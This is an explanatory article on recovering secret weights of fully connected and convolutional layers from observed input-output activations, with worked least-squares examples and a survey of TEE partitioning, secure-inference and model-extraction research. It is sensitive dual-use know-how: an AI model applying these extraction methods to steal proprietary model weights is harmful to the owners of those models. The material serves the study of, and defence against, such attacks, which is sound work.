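# Recovering Linear and Convolutional Layers Exactly from Observed Activations

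## Neural network layers and the activations an observer can see

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does fixed arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The arithmetic depends on the layer's parameters, which are numbers set by training, and a company that pays for the training usually wants to keep them secret. For some layers, the arithmetic is so simple that anyone who records enough inputs and outputs can calculate the parameters, just as two shopping bills can be enough to work out the price of an apple and the price of a pear. How much an observer can recover depends mostly on which lists they can see and how varied those lists are.

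### Layers and where their parameters sit

An activation is a vector of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. In a fully connected layer, each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers plus a constant called a bias. The layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the incoming activation with d entries, y is the outgoing activation with m entries, W is an m-by-d matrix of weights, and b is a vector of the m biases. A convolution applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image or other grid, so each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in one patch. Researchers call both linear layers, although strictly speaking the bias makes them affine.

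Nonlinearities separate the linear layers. Without them, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A very common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. It has no parameters to learn, whereas a fully connected layer that takes 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has 16,781,312.

Most of a network's parameters are in its linear layers. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, report that these layers account for around 95% of the parameters and 99% of the running time in MobileNets, a family of small image networks. In transformers, the architecture used for language models, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, likewise locate the proprietary parameters in the linear operators: the projections into and out of the attention mechanism,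 and the feed-forward layers. Recovering the linear layers would therefore give an observer nearly all of a network's valuable parameters.

An exposed layer has secret weights, but an observer can read its inputs and outputs. An activation pair is a layer's input and output recorded on the same run, and n is the number of pairs the observer has.

### Solving for weights, two at a time

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and no bias, whose secret weights are 2 and 3. An observer sees the input (2, 1) come out as 7 and the input (1, 2) come out as 8. This gives two equations:

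2w₁ + w₂ = 7

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8

Only w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 satisfies both. The observed inputs, stacked as rows, form a 2-by-2 matrix X. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Counting columns gives the same number. X has rank 2, which equals the number of unknown weights.

Now suppose the second input had been (4, 2), with output 14. This observation is the first one doubled, so X has rank 1 and the second equation adds no constraint. The weights (2, 3) fit the data, but so do (3, 1), (0, 7) and every other pair with 2w₁ + w₂ = 7. More inputs along the same direction would not rule out any of these pairs.

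The rank of a matrix doesn't show how close the matrix is to having a lower rank, but its singular values do. These are non-negative numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves lengths along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) has singular values 5 and 0. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values, but a very small one can make the recovered weights sensitive to errors. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) has rank 2, but its smaller singular value is about 0.0005, so an error in the recorded outputs can become about 2,000 times larger in the weights. In practice, people therefore use the numerical rank, which counts only the singular values clearly above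 rounding error.

Real recordings often also have the opposite problem. They give more equations than unknowns, and small errors in the recorded values mean that no weights satisfy every equation. Suppose the observer keeps the first two inputs and adds a third, (1, 1), for which the layer outputs 5 but the recorded value is 5.3. Least squares minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded values, which gives weights of about 2.03 and 3.03.

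The pseudoinverse of X, written X⁺, reduces this to one multiplication, w = X⁺y, where y is now the column of recorded outputs. The form of X⁺ depends on X.

- If X is square and has full rank, X⁺ is the ordinary inverse.
- If X has more rows than columns and its columns are independent, X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped.
- If the columns are not independent, XᵀX has no inverse and that formula fails, but X⁺ still exists. Software builds it from the singular values, taking the reciprocal of each nonzero one and leaving the zeros at zero.

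In that last case, X⁺ gives the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the weight settings that fit the data equally well. For the doubled observation, this solution is (2.8, 1.4), with a sum of squares of 9.8, compared with 13 for the true weights. It reproduces the outputs 7 and 14 exactly but does not match the true weights.

### How a layer comes to be exposed

A company that ships a model on phones or laptops puts the weights on devices its customers control. One defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the usual examples. Running an entire network inside a TEE is about 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). The network often doesn't fit in the TEE's memory either. On the development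 board that Sun and colleagues used, trusted applications shared 14 MB of memory, while AlexNet, an image network from 2012, takes up 242 MB.

So engineers split the network between the TEE and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and activations travel back and forth. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) states that most work on these partitions assumes the device's owner can observe the GPU and its memory. Zhou and colleagues accordingly give their attacker a record of every array of numbers that crosses the boundary. If a linear layer runs in the TEE with GPU work directly before and after it, this attacker can see the layer's input and output activations but not its weights. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that when a shielded convolution has unprotected input and output, an adversary can collect input-output pairs and solve a linear equation for the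 weights. They offer this as a simple example and do not carry out the attack.

To see how often a partition leaves a layer in that position, we can use the five categories into which Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published schemes, based on what the TEE holds. They illustrated the categories on a toy network of four layers: a convolution, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second ReLU. If nobody disguises the data and the device's owner supplies the network's input, an observer outside the TEE can see the following in each category.

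| What the TEE shields | In the toy network | Input of the shielded linear layer | Output of the shielded linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | Second convolution, second ReLU | Visible | Hidden; only the network's final answer comes out |
| Shallow layers | First convolution, first ReLU | Visible | Visible only after the ReLU |
| Large-magnitude weights | The largest weights of both convolutions, both ReLUs | Visible | First convolution: visible only after the ReLU. Second: hidden, as for deep layers |
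| Intermediate layers | First ReLU, second convolution | Easy to compute from visible data | Visible |
| Non-linear layers | Both ReLUs | No linear layer inside | No linear layer inside |

Only the intermediate partition lets an observer obtain the full input and output of a shielded linear layer. The first ReLU is also inside the TEE, but ReLU is a known function, so the observer can apply it to the values the GPU sent in and get the exact input of the second convolution.

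Shielding shallow layers leaves them more exposed than the table suggests. Wherever a ReLU's output is positive, it equals the convolution's output, so the positive entries still give exact equations and only the zeros lose information. This works for a single shielded convolution, but Zhang and colleagues put the first four layers in the TEE for Serdab, the scheme they chose to represent the category. Once a nonlinearity separates two unknown linear layers, the equations are no longer linear in the unknowns.

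When the TEE holds the deep layers, their output is harder to observe than their input. In *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), the last activation computed outside the TEE enters it through shared memory, and only a normalised final output comes back. Zhang and colleagues assume that only a class label comes back, which reveals even less. A full list of class probabilities would be more useful to an observer if the TEE held only the final linear layer, because the logarithms of the probabilities are linear in that layer's input, apart from one constant that all the classes share on a given run.

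However, designers seldom leave intermediate layers unprotected. Of the two systems in this category, *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) multiplies activations by secret random scalars before they leave the TEE. The other, AegisDNN, leaves the layers outside the TEE in plaintext, according to Shen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues list no confidentiality protection for the data it sends out. AegisDNN comes closest to leaving a layer exposed of any system in the classification. But its designers were protecting safety-critical systems against injected faults, so it is a poor example of a failed attempt to keep weights secret.

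Newer schemes mostly shield the non-linear layers. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve earlier systems, and five of them do this, more than use any other approach. The GPU then holds a scrambled version of the weights, which the attacker tries to unscramble. The true activations would still help with that, which is presumably why Sun and colleagues mask them. The TEE adds secret random numbers to an activation before it leaves the TEE and removes their effect afterwards. Sun and colleagues leave the first layer's input and the last layer's output unmasked because the attacker already knows them.

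Hardware may eventually remove the boundary. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that processors with built-in confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, are beginning to run entire large models under protection. An observer then has no traffic in the middle of the network to record. Mao and colleagues point out that most of this hardware is for cloud servers and does not reach phones and laptops. The partition problem therefore remains on consumer devices for now.

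TEEs are one of several settings where an observer can see activations. A test port on a chip, which engineers use to check the circuit, can let an outsider read the values entering and leaving a layer. In secure inference protocols, two or more parties compute a network's output together without showing each other their data, but an unprotected activation that one party sees can reveal the weights. A company that sells access to a language model may offer an interface that returns only outputs, so the observer sees the output half of each activation pair.

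### What counts as recovery

At best, the observer recovers the true W and b, which requires exact data and inputs varied enough to leave a single solution.

With less varied inputs, the observer may recover weights that match the layer on every input seen but not on others. For example, the weights (2.8, 1.4) above are right for every multiple of (2, 1), but for the input (1, 0) they give 2.8 where the layer gives 2. Someone who only wants to run the layer on similar data might never notice the error, but it would mislead anyone who wants to inspect the weights or try unusual inputs.

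If an observer sees a layer's outputs but none of its inputs, the outputs can determine the weights at most up to a change of basis. Suppose y = Wh, with no bias, and the observer sees only y. For any invertible matrix G, a layer with weights WG and input G⁻¹h produces the same output, because WG · G⁻¹h = Wh. No number of outputs can therefore distinguish W from WG unless the observer knows something else about h. Much about the layer still doesn't depend on G, including the number of entries in h.

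The best-known evaluation of TEE partitions, by Zhang and colleagues, tested attacks that train surrogates, meaning substitute models that behave like the original. It did not test solving equations for the shielded layers. The attacker works out the architecture, downloads a public model that shares it, copies in whatever weights the partition leaves on the GPU, and trains the result on the protected model's answers to queries numbering less than 1% of its training set. For ResNet18, an image network, on the ten-class CIFAR10 image set, the surrogate reached 92.61% accuracy against *SOTER*'s partition, compared with 95.91% with no shielding and 19.88% with the whole model inside the TEE.

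Those numbers show weaknesses in the partitions, but they measure how well the copy classifies images, and a copy can do that well with different weights in the shielded layers. The evaluation comes closest to recovering weights with *ShadowNet*, where the attacker used the public model to decode the scrambling and recovered 95% of the scrambled weights. Zhou and colleagues, working on language models three years later, explicitly aim for a useful surrogate, not an exact copy of every parameter.

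A surrogate can be trained through any number of nonlinearities and from labels alone, but the attack Zhang and colleagues ran relied heavily on a public model related to the secret one. Solving the equations requires only the activations on both sides of the layer, with no public model or training.

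## Solving a fully connected layer by least squares

Recovering an exposed layer is a linear regression problem. A fully connected layer follows its formula exactly, so with exact recordings and varied enough inputs, the regression returns the layer's own weights and biases. In statistics, the data usually follow a line only roughly, so the coefficients are estimates.

### The matrix equation

On run i the layer computes yᵢ = Wxᵢ + b. The bias doesn't multiply any input, so the observer appends a 1 to every input and treats the bias as the weight on that 1. The n extended inputs form the rows of X, the augmented input matrix, which has n rows and d + 1 columns. The outputs form the rows of Y, which has n rows and m columns. All the recordings then fit into one equation:

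Y = XA

The unknown matrix A has d + 1 rows and m columns. Its first d rows are Wᵀ and its last row is b.

At the least-squares solution, the sum of the squared entries of Y − XA has zero derivative with respect to every entry of A, which gives Xᵀ(Y − XA) = 0. Rearranging gives XᵀXA = XᵀY, and if XᵀX has an inverse,

A = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

The inverse exists whenever the columns of X are linearly independent. Suppose XᵀXv = 0 for some vector v. Then vᵀXᵀXv, which is the squared length of Xv, is also 0, so Xv = 0. Because the columns are independent, v must be 0.

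Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, recorded on three runs:

| Input | Row of X | Row of Y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 4.5 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 6, 2.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 5 |

X is square here, so the formula reduces to A = X⁻¹Y. By hand it is quicker to subtract equations. The first output gives:

w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 1

3w₁ + w₂ + b = 6

2w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 3

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves w₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 2w₁ − w₂ = 5, so w₂ = −1, and then b = 1. The second output has the same left-hand sides with 4.5, 2.5 and 5 on the right, and the same steps give 0.5, 3 and −2. Writing each row of W in its own brackets, the layer is

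W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]], b = (1, −2)

### Why d + 1 pairs are enough

The number of activation pairs needed does not depend on the number of outputs. The example used three inputs for two outputs, and a third output would not have required another input. Each column of A holds the d weights and the bias of one output neuron, and each equation involves only one column. Every activation pair adds one equation per neuron, so d + 1 pairs give each neuron d + 1 equations for its d + 1 unknowns.

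The inputs must be affinely independent, which means that no flat of dimension d − 1 contains them all. For a layer with two inputs, the three recorded points must not lie on one line, and for a layer with three, the four points must not lie in one plane. Equivalently, the rows of X must be linearly independent. If the third input in the example had been (5, 0), it would have been on the line through (1, 2) and (3, 1). Its equation, 5w₁ + b = 11, is twice the second equation minus the first, so it adds no new constraint. A layer without biases needs no column of ones, and d linearly independent inputs are enough.

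When X has rank d + 1, the solution is unique. If A and A′ both fit exact data, then X(A − A′) = 0. The columns of X are independent, so A = A′. Reordering or rescaling the neurons therefore does not give a second solution.

Attacks that see only a network's inputs and outputs can't recover its weights this exactly. *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (2018) explains why for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. The network computes the same function if its hidden neurons are reordered, or if one neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant. Similarly, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes a procedure in which attackers who see only class labels first find each neuron's weights only up to an unknown multiple. An observer of an exposed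 layer sees each neuron's actual output in a known position, which determines both the neuron's position and the scale of its weights.

### Computing cost and a check on the answer

Forming XᵀX takes about n(d + 1)² multiplications, and forming XᵀY takes about n(d + 1)m. Solving the equations then takes shared work that grows with (d + 1)³, plus about (d + 1)² steps for each output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 8,192 recorded pairs, the total is roughly 700 billion additions and multiplications. A processor that does 100 billion of these operations a second needs about seven seconds.

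Memory isn't much of an obstacle either. XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over the pairs, so an observer can add each pair's contribution to the running totals and then discard the pair. For the layer above, the totals take about 270 MB at double precision, however many pairs go into them. Numerical software often factorizes X directly, because forming XᵀX magnifies rounding errors.

With exactly d + 1 independent pairs, a perfect fit is no evidence that the answer is right, because X is invertible and some A fits any given Y exactly, even if Y contains errors. The observer needs to leave some pairs out of the calculation and predict their outputs. In the example, the recovered layer predicts (6, 9) for the input (4, 3). If the recorded output is (6, 9), there is probably a linear layer between the two recording points. If not, there may be a nonlinearity between them, or the two recordings may come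 from different runs.

The check can't catch weights that are wrong only in directions that none of the recordings cover.

### Choosing the inputs

An observer who can set the layer's input can skip the matrix inversion. The zero vector produces b, and an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere produces b plus column i of W. The example layer turns (0, 0) into (1, −2), which is b. It turns (1, 0) into (3, −1.5), and subtracting b leaves the first column of W, (2, 0.5). It turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), and subtracting b leaves the second column, (−1, 3). This method reduces the arithmetic but still takes d + 1 runs.

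*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) uses this shortcut to attack a secure inference protocol. The client in the attack can add a shift to the activations inside the network but can't read them. It pushes the input of a ReLU far below zero, which forces the output to zero, and then adds the value it wants the next linear layer to receive. To find that layer's output, it has to vary another shift until the network's predicted class changes. Because of this indirect reading, the attack on ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, needed an average of 45.8 runs of the model per parameter. The average relative error in the weights was about 0.004%. Someone who could read the layer's output directly would get a whole column of W from each run.

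Engineers also use the method on their own hardware. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, measured a 16-by-16 array of analog memory cells, where each weight is an electric current, by switching on one input line at a time. When they switched on two neighbouring lines together, electrical interference between the lines made the result smaller than the sum of the two separate readings. The weights measured one line at a time therefore didn't describe how the array behaved on ordinary inputs. A digital layer has no such interference, but on analog hardware an observer would do better to fit the weights using inputs like those the chip normally receives.

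### Counting pairs for a layer of width 4,096

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists the width of LLaMA 7B as 4,096. A layer with that many inputs and a bias needs 4,097 input-output pairs. LLaMA's linear layers have no biases, so 4,096 pairs would be enough.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and applies the same linear layer separately at each token position. Each position therefore supplies one input-output pair, and a document of about 3,000 English words supplies enough pairs to solve for the layer. The exception is the first set of projections in LLaMA, whose input depends only on the token itself. A thousand occurrences of "the" give the observer the same pair a thousand times, so these projections require 4,096 different tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Deeper in the network, the activation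 also depends on the preceding text, so repeated words give new equations.

In a typical transformer, the feed-forward block expands the activation to four times the model's width and then shrinks it again, so the shrinking layer in a model of width 4,096 would have 16,384 inputs and need 16,385 pairs if it has a bias. Each run passes through every layer, so the observer can collect pairs for all the layers at once and needs only as many as the layer with the most inputs requires.

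In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of recovery on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They attacked a protocol in which the client computes the nonlinear layers, and so sees the activations on both sides of every linear layer, in shuffled order. They matched up the entries across runs, then solved for the weights, which were correct except that their rows and columns were also shuffled. The widest layer input in Pythia-70m has 2,048 entries, but they used 32,768 queries, 16 times as many, at an estimated cost of under a dollar. They needed the extra queries because the matching only works on activations that are almost identical, and almost identical inputs give almost redundant equations. An observer who sees the activations unshuffled can use ordinary text, which gives much more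 varied inputs, so I expect the multiple to be smaller in that case.

### Outputs seen after an invertible nonlinearity

The observer often sees a layer's output only after a nonlinearity. If the function is invertible, the observer applies its inverse to the recorded values and solves as before. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) make this point in *SLIP-SEC*, where they design a way to split a model between a trusted server and a customer's device.

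*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration, an attack on logistic regression. This classifier computes a single linear output t = w·x + b from a d-dimensional input x and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Cloud services at the time returned p along with the predicted class. Since t = log(p/(1 − p)), each query gives one linear equation in w and b, and d + 1 queries with independent inputs are necessary and sufficient to recover them.

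They tested this on six two-class data sets with between 2 and 112 input features. They trained a model on 70% of each data set and then extracted it with d + 1 random queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies predicted the same class as the originals on all the held-out data and on random inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. Testing on both kinds of input makes this good evidence, because a copy that only imitated the model on typical data would probably have failed on the random inputs.

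For more than two classes, the usual output function is softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the total. Tramèr and colleagues treated the resulting equations as nonlinear and solved them by numerical optimization. For a five-class model with 105 features, and so 530 unknowns, 530 queries gave perfect agreement. However, subtracting one class's log probability from the others cancels the constant that all the classes share and leaves linear equations:

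log pₖ − log p₁ = (wₖ − w₁)·x + (bₖ − b₁)

In exact arithmetic, 106 queries would have been enough for that model.

Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) used this subtraction in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. Their targets were text classifiers that combine BERT, a public language model that turns a sentence into a vector, with a private linear layer that turns the vector into class scores. The service returns only log probabilities, but an attacker can run BERT to compute the private layer's inputs. The attacker can't choose these inputs freely, because that would require finding a sentence that produces any given vector. The paper proves that vectors drawn uniformly at random from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1, so random inputs are enough if they are distributed this way. Real BERT vectors may not be, so the experiments are better evidence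 that they are varied enough.

When the owner had trained only the private layer, the copies predicted the same class as the original on every test input. For a two-class sentiment task, this took d + 1 queries, where d is the vector width, so 769 for BERT-base (d = 768) and 513 for BERT-small (d = 512). A three-class task took 2d queries. Matching classes is a looser test than comparing weights. The true weights can be determined only up to a shared shift in this setting, because adding the same vector to every row of W leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

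The method did much worse when the owner had also adjusted BERT during training, because the attacker's vectors then only approximated the real ones. Agreement fell to 83% and 79% on the sentiment task, with 1,821 queries, and to 44% on the three-class task, where random guessing gets about a third right. Owners have a good reason to adjust BERT even if they aren't worried about theft, since doing so raised the BERT-base classifier's accuracy from 75% to 91% on the sentiment task and from 43% to 83% on the three-class task. Few people would have wanted to deploy the classifiers that the method extracted perfectly, which were trained without this adjustment.

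Recent work still uses a public encoder with a private last layer. *Gecko* (2026) does this for private inference on images and tests extraction by training surrogates on the returned probabilities. After 6,400 queries, a surrogate that kept the public encoder fixed scored 55.81%, while one that trained all its layers scored 85.71%. This test doesn't settle how well the private layer is protected. If that layer is linear and followed by a softmax, and the service returns precise probabilities, an attacker could solve for the layer instead of training a surrogate.

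### Outputs seen after a ReLU

ReLU has no inverse, so only its positive outputs give equations. A zero just means that w·x + b ≤ 0. *Representation Learning and Recovery in the ReLU Model* (2018) uses the same split between equations and inequalities in its recovery problem. If a ReLU followed the example layer, the input (0, 3) would give the first neuron a value of −2 before the ReLU, and the observer would see 0 and learn only that 3w₂ + b ≤ 0. This rules out some values of w₂ and b but doesn't determine either.

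Each neuron's usable rows are therefore those from runs on which its output was positive. The observer takes those rows of X, checks that they have rank d + 1, and solves for that neuron alone. The usable inputs all lie on one side of a hyperplane, but this by itself doesn't prevent a full solution, because a half-space has as many dimensions as the whole space.

Using only the runs on which a neuron is positive requires more recordings and more arithmetic. A neuron that is positive on a fraction p of runs needs about (d + 1)/p runs in total, so at width 4,096 a neuron that is positive half the time needs around 8,200 runs, and one that is positive 1% of the time needs around 410,000. The neurons also no longer share one matrix, so the observer has to factorize a different matrix for each. With 4,096 neurons and 8,192 usable rows for each, the calculation takes three or four hours instead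 of seven seconds on the same processor, which is still a modest amount of computation.

A neuron that never fires in the recordings stays unknown. Large models can have many such neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter ReLU language model, over 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. Some may be unable to fire, and others may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text. An observer can give such a neuron zero weights and match every recording, but the copy will be wrong if a pattern that activates the neuron appears later.

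Many transformers use GELU in place of ReLU. GELU is smoother and dips slightly below zero before coming back up, so two different inputs can produce the same small negative output. Each positive output comes from only one input, which the observer can recover numerically and use in the same way.

### What merges into one matrix

The regression recovers the whole linear map between the two recording points, so if several components lie between them, the result combines their parameters. Chen and Fan list normalization, addition and consecutive linear layers among the operations that merge this way in image networks.

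After training, batch normalization, which is common in those networks, multiplies each output by a fixed number and adds another. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats a linear layer and its batch normalization as one transformation with one set of combined weights. These weights compute the same outputs, so they are enough to run the layer.

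Transformers normalize differently, dividing each activation vector by a measure of its own size and then multiplying entry j by a learned scale gⱼ. The division isn't linear, but its formula is known, so an observer who sees the vector beforehand can compute it and solve for the rest. The result is W with column j multiplied by gⱼ, and the observer can't separate the two factors from the data. If the normalization also adds a learned shift c, the recovered bias is Wc + b. Some versions first subtract the average of the entries, which leaves the inputs one dimension short of what a unique solution needs.

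Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, so the observer recovers the product W₂W₁ and the bias W₂b₁ + b₂. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and more data won't show which pair the network uses. The product's rank does give a minimum size for the activation between the layers, since an activation with 64 entries limits the rank to at most 64, however large the product is.

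A skip connection carries an earlier activation past a layer and adds it to the output. If it carries the layer's own input, the output is x + Wx + b, and the observer can subtract x before solving. Some skip connections, including some in ResNet-18, instead apply their own secret weights V to a different visible activation z, so the output is Wx + Vz + b. The observer can then place z beside x in each row of X and solve for W, V and b together, which takes one more pair than the total number of entries in x and z.

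## Solving a convolutional layer from image patches

A convolution uses the same weights at every position of an image, so each position supplies its own activation pair, and one image can provide thousands. Once the observer has rearranged the image into patches, ordinary least squares recovers the weights as it does for a fully connected layer.

### Rearranging an image into patches

A convolutional layer might have a 3-by-3 kernel, 64 input channels and 64 output channels. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up an activation, like the red, green and blue grids of a colour photograph. To compute one output number, the layer takes the 3-by-3 window around a position in all 64 input channels, multiplies each of the 576 numbers by its own weight, and adds up the products and a bias. Each output channel has its own 576 weights and its own bias.

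The observer writes the numbers from each window, or patch, in a row with a 1 at the end. These rows form X. The outputs at the same positions form Y, with one column per output channel, and Y = XA holds as before. Programmers call this rearrangement im2col, or im2row when the patches form rows, as in *Parallel Multi Channel Convolution using General Matrix Multiplication* (2017). Deep learning software such as Caffe and Torch uses it to run convolutions, according to *BF-IMNA* (2024), because computers multiply large matrices very efficiently.

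If the layer pads the image with a border of zeros, a 56-by-56 input gives a 56-by-56 output. One image then gives 3,136 equations for the 577 unknowns of each output channel, over five times the minimum.

The observer could instead treat the layer as fully connected, with the whole activation of 200,704 numbers as its input. *Towards Efficient and Secure Delivery of Data for Deep Learning with Privacy-Preserving* (2019) writes convolutions this way, as a matrix with copies of the kernel weights in some entries and zeros elsewhere. For this layer, the matrix would have about 40 billion entries, over 99.7% of them zero, and only 36,864 separate weights. Solving for the matrix without using the pattern of zeros and repeated weights would require 200,705 images.

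Deeper layers usually have smaller maps and more channels. A 3-by-3 layer with 512 input channels on 7-by-7 maps has 4,609 unknowns per output channel, and each image provides only 49 equations, so solving for them takes at least 95 images.

An observer who can set the layer's input needs only one image in the 56-by-56 case. If one channel contains a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the nine outputs around that point each equal one of the channel's nine weights plus the bias. The image has room for 64 such points, one per channel, spaced so that no patch contains two of them. Outputs whose patches contain no point equal the bias.

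### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a layer slides a kernel of two weights along a sequence and adds a bias. The input 1, 3, 2, 5 produces the output 0, 5, 0.

| Patch | Row of X | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 1 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| (2, 5) | 2, 5, 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2k₁ − k₂ = 5, and subtracting it from the third gives k₁ + 2k₂ = 0. The kernel is therefore (2, −1), and the bias is 1.

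When the same layer receives the ramp 1, 2, 3, 4, it outputs 1, 2, 3. The patches are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). In every patch the second number is one more than the first, so all three lie on a line. The kernel (2, −1) with bias 1 fits the data, but so do (1, 0) with bias 0 and (0, 1) with bias −1. Extending the ramp would not resolve the ambiguity, because every new patch would lie on the same line.

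### Persistent excitation

The same problem arises in system identification, which infers a system's behavior from records of its inputs and outputs. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it is varied enough to determine the unknowns. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. A sequence is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix whose columns are its windows of length k has linearly independent rows. For a one-dimensional convolution with a kernel of width k, this matrix is the transpose of the patch matrix without its column of ones.

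The ramp passes this test at order 2 because (1, 2) and (2, 3) are linearly independent, so it would determine a two-weight kernel without a bias. *From Time Series to Affine Systems* (Padoan, Eising and Markovsky, 2025) gives the matching condition for systems with a constant offset, such as a bias. It adds a row of ones to the window matrix and requires the rank to be one higher. The ramp fails this condition because its matrix still has rank 2 instead of the required 3.

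Padoan and colleagues also prove that any sequence that passes the ordinary test at order k + 1 passes the offset test at order k. The converse is false. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 5 passes the offset test at order 2 but not the ordinary test at order 3, which requires at least five numbers.

The windows can come from more than one record. Van Waarde and colleagues show that several short records can be persistently exciting together even when none of them is on its own. For example, the observer of the ramp might also see the two-number input 1, 3 produce the output 0. This patch lies off the line, so adding it to the others determines the kernel. Similarly, images that each vary too little to determine a layer can determine it together, as long as they don't all lack the same kind of variation.

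A window matrix can pass the rank test and still have a very small singular value, which magnifies recording errors. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) therefore sets a minimum for the smallest singular value. With the column of ones included, the sequences 1, 3, 2, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4.1 both determine the kernel, but the smallest singular value is about 0.37 for the first and only 0.024 for the second.

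### How much neighbouring patches add

Natural images often resemble the ramp because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This smoothness causes most of the trouble. Adjacent 3-by-3 patches also share six of their nine positions, but overlap alone does no harm, since the patches of 1, 3, 2, 5 overlap too. A clear sky repeats nearly the same patch thousands of times. Shading that gets steadily lighter or darker, at any slope and in any direction, gives at most four independent equations for the ten unknowns of a one-channel 3-by-3 kernel, so the rest must come from edges, texture and noise.

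In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how widely colour patches spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The spread fell roughly exponentially from the strongest direction to the weakest. The ratio between the two was about 100 for small ImageNet pictures and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the patches vary in every direction, enough of them would determine a kernel completely if the recordings were exact. With noisy recordings, the error in the kernel would be about 100 to 1,000 times larger along the weakest direction than along the strongest.

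They also estimated that the patches have an intrinsic dimension of only about 10% of their number of entries, even after rescaling to make the spread more uniform. Recovery may still be possible, because the estimate measures the dimension of a possibly curved surface on which the patches lie, and a curved surface can span a much larger space. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but three points on it are enough to solve for two weights and a bias.

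Those measurements used raw pixels, but most convolutional layers receive activations from earlier layers. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that training makes the signals inside a network low-dimensional, so they stop being persistently exciting. However, they analyze this effect theoretically only for deep linear networks.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports a gentler decline in a slightly modified ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The variance of the activations along the k-th strongest direction was roughly proportional to 1/k, so the standard deviation along the hundredth direction was about a tenth of that along the first. In this account, each layer's weights reduce the number of dimensions and the nonlinearity expands it again, which may explain why an analysis without nonlinearities gives a more pessimistic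 result. These measurements were made on whole activations rather than the patches cut from them. Patches also contain correlations between neighbouring positions, so their weakest directions probably have less variance than the 1/k rule suggests.

### Recovering convolutions to repair them

In *MILR*, Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020) solved for convolutional weights from a layer's inputs and outputs to repair damaged memory. Their system stores known-good activations at certain points in a network. If errors corrupt a layer's weights, the system works out the layer's correct input and output from the stored activations and solves for the weights again. Because it handles the bias separately, a full solution needs at least as many output positions as there are weights in one filter (the kernel for one output channel).

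To test this, Ponader and colleagues replaced every weight in a layer with a random value and then ran the repair. Damaging the first convolution of a digit-recognition network cut its accuracy to 46.9% of the original level, and the repair brought it back to 100%. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the repair raised accuracy from 12.0% of the original level to 100%. Both layers had more equations than unknowns, with 676 positions for 9 weights per filter in the first and 1,024 for 27 in the second. However, they report only the accuracy, not how far the repaired weights were from the originals.

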